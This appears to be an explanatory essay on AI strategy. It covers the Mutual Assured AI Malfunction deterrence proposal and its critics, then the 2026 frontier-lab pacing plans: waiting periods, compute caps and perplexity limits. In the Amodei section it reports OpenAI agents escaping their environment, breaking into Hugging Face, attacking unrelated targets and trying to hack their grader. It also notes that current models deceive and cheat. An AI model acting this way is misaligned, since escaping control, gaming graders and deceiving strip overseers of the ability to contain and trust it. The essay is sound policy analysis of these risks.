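*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of restraint called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tries to get far ahead of its rivals in AI can expect them to sabotage the attempt, which gives it a reason not to try. Unlike a ban on superintelligence, this could start without governments agreeing on a limit or letting anyone check that they kept to it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they published the paper in March 2025.

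### Why a rival's project would be frightening

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI research that no longer needs people. Suppose a company builds an AI system that is as good as the best human researchers and works 100 times as fast, then runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, the company would make a decade of AI progress in a year. They call this recursive self-improvement without human researchers an "intelligence recursion". It could make a small lead too large to close.

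The leading state might then invent weapons faster than anyone could respond to them. New cyberweapons or drones might let it coerce its rivals, though their nuclear weapons would still protect them from destruction. But if it could track all their submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down all their missiles, it would no longer be vulnerable to nuclear retaliation and could impose whatever terms it liked.

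*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" for the possibility that the only country with powerful AI would use it to undermine another country's survival. Governments could fear this long before anyone knew whether it was technically possible. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that the danger comes from the gap between two countries' AI capabilities, not from any particular threshold. China would probably remain a great power if its systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones, even if the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier.

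A rival's failure would be dangerous too. Hendrycks and colleagues think that anyone who ran fully automated AI research at full speed would probably lose control of it, even with the best existing safeguards. They worry that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. By comparison, Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, would accept a risk of no more than three in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

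Other states would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expected the project would succeed. Governments have considered such attacks before. In the early 1960s, American officials seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme.

### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the ways a state could interfere with a rival's AI project on an escalation ladder. It starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

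They also think a state would struggle to protect its project. Frontier AI depends on huge data centres above ground. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

MAIM is partly a prediction. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that they expected it to become the default as countries recognized the possibility. They also recommend ways to make the threats safer, because states that threaten each other without any shared understanding could easily start a war by accident.

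Rivals would tell each other which actions would provoke which kinds of sabotage, so that neither mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would improve their ability to carry out cyber sabotage, so that they had an option to try before missiles. They would also build large data centres away from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences.

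Inspections would help each side tell whether a data centre was being used to pursue superintelligence or to run ordinary consumer services. Human inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine a site's code and report only whether the site was breaking the rules. Eventually the rivals might install jointly controlled off-switches.

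### Terrorists, chips and economic strength

Threats of sabotage can deter only those who weigh the consequences. A terrorist group with a capable AI system might use it to make a biological weapon despite any threat. The strategy therefore also includes nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI away from such groups. Governments would license sales of advanced chips, track where the chips go and punish smugglers. Companies would guard the files that contain their most capable models, check the identity of customers who want sensitive capabilities, and train the models to refuse requests for help with weapons.

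Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security strong enough to keep out well-funded terrorists, but not strong enough to defeat the most capable intelligence services. This fits their scheme, because rivals couldn't watch or disrupt a lab's work if no foreign service could penetrate it.

The remaining part of the strategy is competition. States would still try to become richer and stronger through AI. Hendrycks and colleagues treat chips as the most urgent problem because the West depends on Taiwan for the most advanced ones, and a Chinese invasion could cut off its supply. They want Western countries to build their own chip factories, manufacture drones, and make it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate.

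Competition is in tension with deterrence. Domestic chip factories make a country less vulnerable to a crisis over Taiwan, but they also give it more capacity to race to develop AI, and a rival can't easily tell which purpose the country built them for.

### When sabotage would deter

Whether the threat of sabotage works depends on how a government compares racing with holding back. Let *x* be the chance that rivals both detect its project in time and stop it. Let *G* be the gain if the project succeeds, *C* the cost if rivals stop it, and *R* the value of restraint. A government that races gains *G* with probability 1 − *x* and loses *C* with probability *x*, so the threat deters it when

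(1 − *x*)*G* − *xC* < *R*.

This is the same as saying that *x* must exceed (*G* − *R*)/(*G* + *C*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *G* is 100, *C* is 50 and *R* is 20, since nobody knows the real numbers. Then *x* must exceed 80/150, or about 0.53, for the threat to work. If rivals have a 70 per cent chance of detecting the project in time and a 70 per cent chance of stopping it once they have, *x* is 0.49 and the threat fails, because racing is worth 26.5 and restraint 20. If both chances rise to 80 per cent, *x* is 0.64 and the threat works, because racing is then worth 4.

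The next table changes the starting example in several ways. Its numbers are also illustrative.

| Situation | *G* | *C* | *R* | *x* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 50 | 20 | 0.53 |
| A much larger prize | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 0.93 |
| A harsher punishment | 100 | 200 | 20 | 0.27 |
| Restraint leaves the state exposed to a rival that cheats | 100 | 50 | −30 | 0.87 |
| The state fears losing control of its own project | 40 | 50 | 20 | 0.22 |

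MAIM faces a serious difficulty because sabotage has to be more reliable when the prize is bigger, and the paper describes superintelligence as a route to complete dominance. For a 0.93 chance of stopping a project, rivals would need about a 97 per cent chance each of detecting it and of sabotaging it once detected. They could threaten a harsher punishment instead, but that would mean attacking things other than the AI project, which is much closer to ordinary war.

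Fear of losing control, by contrast, makes a government easier to deter. In the last row, the government thinks that an unstopped project has a one-in-five chance of escaping control, which would mean a loss of 200. Its expected gain is then 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or 40, and even fairly unreliable sabotage would deter it. Convincing governments of this danger might therefore strengthen deterrence as much as better spying would.

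*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which uses game theory to work out when self-interest would lead states to pause, discusses earlier arguments that the AI race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, whereas in a trust dilemma each prefers to hold back if it believes the other will too. If the race is a trust dilemma, reassurance could achieve some of what MAIM is meant to achieve through threats.

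### Can rivals see enough?

Detection may be the weaker half of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would be watching the wrong things. Spies and satellites can find chips and data centres, but a better algorithm can matter as much and is much harder to detect. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that cost much less than leading American ones.

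Arnold also worries that a breakthrough could happen too fast for an intelligence agency to interpret it in time. At least a dozen American labs work on frontier models, some at several sites, so a rival would have a lot to watch. Spying could itself increase tension, because the information a government uses to gauge a rival's progress may also help it catch up.

Either a false alarm or a missed threat could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real bid until it was too late to stop it. Arnold fears that each side would try to attack first because it expected the other to attack.

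Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), both of the Center for AI Safety, answered the main critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, because governments that can't see what their rivals are doing will fear the worst with or without MAIM. They argue that MAIM gives those governments a reason to accept inspections. They add that frontier projects are fairly exposed for now, since the data centres are enormous and give off a lot of heat, and most labs have lax security.

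This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't address the possibility that MAIM makes errors more harmful. A government that has already planned attacks on AI projects may be quicker to act on a false report. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) retells a CNN story about a false report of a different kind. In the spring of 2026, an American military analyst used a language model to write an intelligence report, which contained the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship.

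However, Arnold's fear of a rush to attack first seems somewhat overstated. A nuclear first strike can destroy the weapons the enemy would use to retaliate, but sabotaging a rival's AI project leaves its missiles and most of its hackers untouched. The temptation to strike first would grow if states relied on their best AI systems for cyberattacks, because the project and the weapon would then be in the same data centre.

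### Where is the line?

In April 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *Refining MAIM*, a personal view by David Abecassis that tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. For example, the state making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out, and the threatened state must care about the consequences. Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest weakness is its red line, the activity that would trigger sabotage. Rivals must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly, and nobody should be able to build the dangerous system without crossing it.

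Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as one such line. Abecassis objects that it comes very late. A lab that already uses AI to write software might be able to automate its research and gain a decisive advantage before a foreign government noticed and responded. The lab could also approach the line gradually, giving AI systems a little more of the research each month, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of this process have arguably begun, because AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering.

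An earlier line would give rivals more time but would be harder to draw. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, whatever its developer intended. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

Abecassis also finds the argument for inspections circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs inspections to tell when to carry out its threat.

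Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. If those projections are wrong, inspections could help states enforce an earlier line. They also deny that a line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

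The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks. If the grid went down, everyone would know, and the United States could then decide whether the attack was bad enough to answer. No equally obvious event would mark automated research, and rivals who waited might no longer be able to respond. The circularity is less of a problem, because two states that both feared sabotage could trade inspections. But this would need some cooperation from the start, and part of MAIM's appeal was that it seemed to need very little.

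### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Three RAND strategists, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised MAIM in a 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr restates their objections in an early 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. They also argue that if each country watched the other for signs of a breakthrough, this could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

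Threats of sabotage might also provoke threats in return. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite this threat as a success for ambiguity, but it could also protect an American superintelligence project from sabotage, because China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

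Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect governments to accept this as they come to understand superintelligence, just as they came to accept mutual nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that a clear escalation ladder would reduce misunderstandings and slow bids for dominance. This is plausible, but a government already close to superintelligence is the least likely to regard sabotage of its project as someone else's self-defence.

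They are more convincing when they explain why MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show the difference. In the nuclear case, a first strike pays only if its value to the attacker exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π,

where π is the chance that it disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the up-front cost. Suppose *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10. If π is 0.9, the strike has to be worth about 122. If π is only 0.1, it has to be worth 9,100. Weapons that would survive an attack therefore make attacking first much less attractive.

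The model's AI race has no such retaliation. If the leader controls its superintelligence, it dominates its rival completely, and if it loses control, the rival suffers as well. The threat therefore has to take effect before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and describe MAIM as preemption. They say it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, because it doesn't depend on punishing someone after an attack.

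Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but the comparison hasn't helped their case so far. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, published in November 2026 by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away the programme have not yet succeeded. Supporters could reply that Iran still has no bomb and that delay is all they need. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter the attacks, whereas China and the United States both have them.

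Delay may not be enough if a developer can rebuild. Abecassis notes that developers can return to an earlier version of a damaged model, and that the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In exercises he has taken part in, where people play the American and Chinese governments, the two sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, but both kept making progress, though more slowly.

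If there are repeated attempts, rivals have to stop every one. If *x* is 0.64 for each attempt, their chance of stopping three in a row is about 0.26. They would probably watch more closely after the first attempt, so the actual chance may be higher.

Rehman and colleagues also argued in the RAND commentary that a state that halts its AI programme voluntarily loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, because both lose the programme. If so, *R* equals −*C*, and the deterrence condition becomes (1 − *x*)(*G* + *C*) < 0. No value of *x* satisfies this condition, so the threat of sabotage would never deter a state from trying.

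Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM could be useful even against such a state. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and everyone else would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. They also suggest aiming the threats at the riskiest methods so that developers choose safer ones. This is probably the better reply, because a state can give up fully automated research and still have a large and profitable AI industry.

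### Protecting AI projects instead of exposing them

Two of the three RAND strategists have since proposed alternatives. Under Mazarr's, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, closely monitor each other's progress, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. They would also make their AI projects, infrastructure and societies better able to withstand attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly aims to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

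These proposals reverse MAIM's advice about data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want them exposed, because a country that fortifies its AI project may be preparing to race, whereas Mazarr wants to disperse, conceal and defend them, because exposed targets tempt an attacker. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, since peace then depended on each side knowing that a first strike would fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes an older idea closer to Mazarr's view, a 2022 suggestion by Baum and colleagues that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure.

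Much of this disagreement depends on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps, with some fields advancing well before others, so that neither country faces a moment when it must attack or submit. If that is right, MAIM would create a risk of war to prevent something unlikely to happen. But if automated research produced a large lead within months, defences and promises of non-interference would mainly protect whichever country was ahead.

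Rendall and colleagues take a position between these views. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they think either might risk war if it saw the rival's AI systems rapidly improving themselves, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If so, the threat of sabotage would become most believable at about the point where Abecassis fears sabotage would come too late.

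### More than two countries

Most of the debate assumes that only the United States and China matter. With more countries involved, a racing state would be harder to protect from sabotage. If one rival has a 0.49 chance of detecting and stopping a project, the threat fails in the starting example. If two rivals each have that chance and act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.51², or about 0.74, well above the 0.53 needed. Their chances wouldn't be fully independent, though, because a project that one rival can't find may be hard for others to find too.

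There would also be more false alarms. If each of three countries had a 5 per cent chance a year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 14 per cent. Untraceable sabotage becomes more dangerous when there are several suspects, because Washington might blame Beijing for another country's sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

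A more organised version could put the most powerful chips in a few shared sites and give every member a way to switch them off. That would reduce the need for spying and make mistaken attacks less likely. It would also be close to an international monopoly in which any member could veto further progress, so it would face some of the problems that defeated the Baruch Plan.

### A balance or a ban?

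Hendrycks and colleagues say that their measures would stabilise progress without halting it. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because they think states would break a treaty backed by neither verification nor the threat of force. They compare light, medium and strict controls, and class their strategy as medium, along with the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates. They class the Biological Weapons Convention as light and the Baruch Plan as strict.

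But MAIM would deter much the same project that a treaty would forbid, since neither power could safely begin fully automated AI research on its own. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that economic growth and better relations will eventually allow states to supervise a slow version of this research together, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on sharing the benefits. Until then, MAIM would in effect prohibit the research without requiring states to sign anything.

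MAIM differs from a treaty mainly in who applies the rule. Each power sets its own limit, decides whether its rival has exceeded it and carries out the punishment, whereas treaty members would agree on the limit and on how to judge violations. States could start sooner under MAIM, but they would have more chances to misunderstand one another.

States could also combine the two. Hendrycks and Khoja describe inspections and escalation ladders as "scaffolding" for agreements that states could enforce. Abecassis would use deterrence to prevent advanced AI altogether, drawing the line at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor than automated research. He recalls that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, called for a moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a non-member's rogue data centre by airstrike.

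How far MAIM remains a balance depends on what states fear. If they fear domination, they will care about the gap between their AI projects. According to a comment defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article, states would have less reason for sabotage if they were confident the gap would stay small. Two countries could then approach superintelligence side by side without provoking each other, even though the world would have two projects that might escape control. If states mainly fear loss of control, a rival's project is dangerous even when it is level with their own. But a government that took this fear seriously would also have to stop its own project, and threatening to sabotage its rival wouldn't prove that it had stopped.

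## Slowing without stopping: company pacing plans and US-China talks

In 2026, frontier AI companies began asking for a way to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for pacing AI development, and the American and Chinese governments started to talk about AI risks. The companies' plans would let every developer keep working, so they are closer to arms control than to disarmament. They are also modest so far. By one estimate, the rule Anthropic is now trying out would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

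### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among them, according to Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

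The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development, so that the world could slow it down if needed. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within a day or so, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that people across the industry thought a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. This may be why employees would ask a government to restrain their own employers. If the companies really would slow down once they were sure the others would too, they are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and they need a way to check on each other more than they need punishments.

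"Pacing" was still a vague word. A week later the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defined it in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) as moderating when AI systems above a specified level of capability are developed in a given country or in the world. That definition doesn't set the level or explain how to slow anyone down. In November, Leicht (2026) still complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would involve. Leicht likes the idea, and thinks a full pause would be a blunder if developers later had to resume from a worse position. But he warned that without a definite mechanism, opponents would attack proposals nobody had made and supporters would promise benefits that never arrived.

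### Amodei's three steps

In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, supplied some of the missing detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

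The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage. Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults might take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

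OpenAI had reached a similar view. It paused parts of its frontier development after the break-in, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. (To align a model is to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.)

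Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models at the time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models deceive and cheat, so researchers can study them to find out what goes wrong. He believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

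His plan had three steps, which governments and companies could take in any order:

| Step | What would happen | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts get the same kind of access as employees, and check that the company keeps its safety commitments | One company at a time; Anthropic committed to it at once |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | The companies, with help from their governments |
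| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones | The United States and China above all |

The evaluators are there to make the rest of the plan verifiable. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Weapons inspectors have rarely had this kind of access. A chemical plant can go for years without a visit from the OPCW, while an embedded evaluator could notice a new training run in the week it started. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, which is one reason Amodei wants governments to require them.

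### A waiting period for new models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps for the whole industry. He also listed five principles for an American law. The law would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators. It would also set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and pace frontier development more generally.

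Under this law, the government could block a dangerous model's release, its training, or its use inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they obey the rules.

The speed limit is the most original part. Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. Anthropic has used models for years to filter data and speed up the arithmetic on its chips, and nobody finds this alarming. At the other extreme is what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model would build its successor, and that successor would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. He thinks models may be able to do this soon and that it would be dangerous for any company to let them.

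Amodei would require a waiting period. After a company developed a significantly more capable model, it could not use that model to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. This would give people some time to study each model before it influenced the next one. The company could keep doing research with its older models in the meantime.

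Anthropic is trying a shorter version "as an experiment". For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving AI capabilities. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

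### How much time this would buy

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delays with a model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports results for two milestones. The first is an AI system that matches the best human researchers at AI research, which would fully automate that research. The second is a system that can automate nearly all white-collar work. The last row of the table comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a rival proposal by two of Lifland's colleagues.

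| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Pretraining delayed once by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| No more than 15 per cent of compute for research on capabilities | About a year to an explosive acceleration in AI progress |

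These estimates depend on some generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the 60 to 90 day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might make many small upgrades without waiting. The 14-day figures are based on the rule staying in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. Each figure for the two waiting periods is the middle of a wide range of possible results.

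It may be surprising that a wait of two or three months, repeated for each new model, delays the automation of research by only two months. A simplified calculation helps to explain it. Suppose a new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one, and the company has to wait *L* days before using it. During the wait the company does *L* days of research at the old speed. With the new model, the same work would have taken *L*/*s* days. The wait therefore costs it

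*L* − *L*/*s* = *L*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, a 75-day wait delays research by 12.5 days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is 37.5 days, and if it makes research five times as fast, 60 days. For a 14-day wait, the delays are about 2, 7 and 11 days. A waiting period therefore has very little effect while AI contributes little to research and more as AI takes over, though the delay is always shorter than the wait. This may also be why Lifland finds a longer delay for white-collar work, since more models come before that milestone and the later ones would speed up research the most.

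The one-off delay to pretraining achieves even less, because researchers keep working during the six weeks and can use what they learned when the training run starts. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but the comparison is still striking because six weeks sounds like a larger sacrifice than 14 days.

Larsen and Dean would instead limit the compute used for research. Each company would regularly disclose how it divided its chips between research and serving customers, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. In their example, a company cuts the share of compute it uses to improve capabilities from 64 per cent to 19 per cent and uses most of the rest to serve customers, so it would still earn money from the chips. They think a year's delay would probably not be enough to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use that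 time to agree on something more durable.

Compute caps and waiting periods could work together. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), by Lifland and Romeo Dean, judges caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long run. Both require somebody to decide which work counts as improving capabilities. For example, making a model better at finding errors in its own reasoning might be safety research, capabilities research or both.

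### What should a limit measure?

OpenAI's plan starts with a model's capability rather than how a company uses it. On the same day as Amodei's sequel, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to keep people in charge while the company continues building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. To go beyond each limit, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards.

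Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a measure. A language model reads text and assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each word fragment) that might come next. Suppose it assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to four successive words in a text. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and its fourth root is about 0.35. Perplexity is one divided by that root, or about 2.8, roughly as if the model were choosing among three equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

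Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for this measure eight days earlier and published OpenAI's figures, although they would help competitors see where the company stood. He thinks most of a modern AI system's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so he favors tracking progress at prediction. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that the measure has held up well while models have outgrown many of the tests designed for them.

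Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman's proposal didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his company's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought perplexity had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for doing well at tasks such as writing code. Lorica highlights two of Anthropic's concerns: under such a limit, companies would have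 a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the time gained to find better ways to train models.

Models with similar perplexity after pretraining can differ considerably in capability. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which a limit on perplexity wouldn't restrict.

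Ivanov tried to measure this gap across many models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress by less than that, because companies that couldn't improve their pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

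SALT I froze missile launchers but not warheads, and the superpowers then put more warheads on their missiles. A limit on perplexity would also restrict the part of the work that is easiest to measure, and developers could turn to reinforcement learning instead. That might be worse, since reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

Companies might also game the perplexity measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a company that builds a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its measured perplexity is infinite and it passes any limit. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. A company could also change its training for honest reasons that happened to raise measured perplexity.

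They also worry about overhang, progress that builds up unused because of a limit. Researchers would keep finding better training methods while the cap was in force, so if the cap ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it. Schelling had a similar fear about low levels of armament. But Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI, including their own, has this problem, and that time gained now can be worth a faster rise later.

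All three would still like companies to adopt the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think egregious cheating would probably be discovered, and that amending a flawed standard is easier than creating a new one. SALT I offers some support for the second point, since later negotiators improved on its crude limits.

### Too little, and too convenient?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day pledge is so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, but after the second he decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50. He assumes that there will be six more generations of Claude before nobody can stop it, so the pledge adds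 at most 84 days (6 × 14).

Even 84 days is probably too high, because Häggström deliberately assumed that no progress would happen during each wait, whereas Lifland's model lets research continue. The two estimates use different endpoints, so they aren't strictly comparable, but both suggest that the trial delays progress by between two weeks and three months.

Lifland thinks the trial is also good practice for a longer wait, and a company that has never kept its best model out of its own research will have to learn how. But Häggström's main complaint is a moral one, that Anthropic won't adopt the 60 to 90 day rule until its competitors have to follow it too. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

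Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose great benefits, and he believes that developers can make AI safe. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to think they couldn't. He also believes that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replies that to lead this race Anthropic must also race towards superintelligence, and so it encourages everyone else to join both races.

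This argument depends largely on how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, a 60 to 90 day waiting period combined with other measures might provide a useful part of that time. Lifland expects it to take many years, in which case the waiting period would mostly just delay a disaster. He would rather the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

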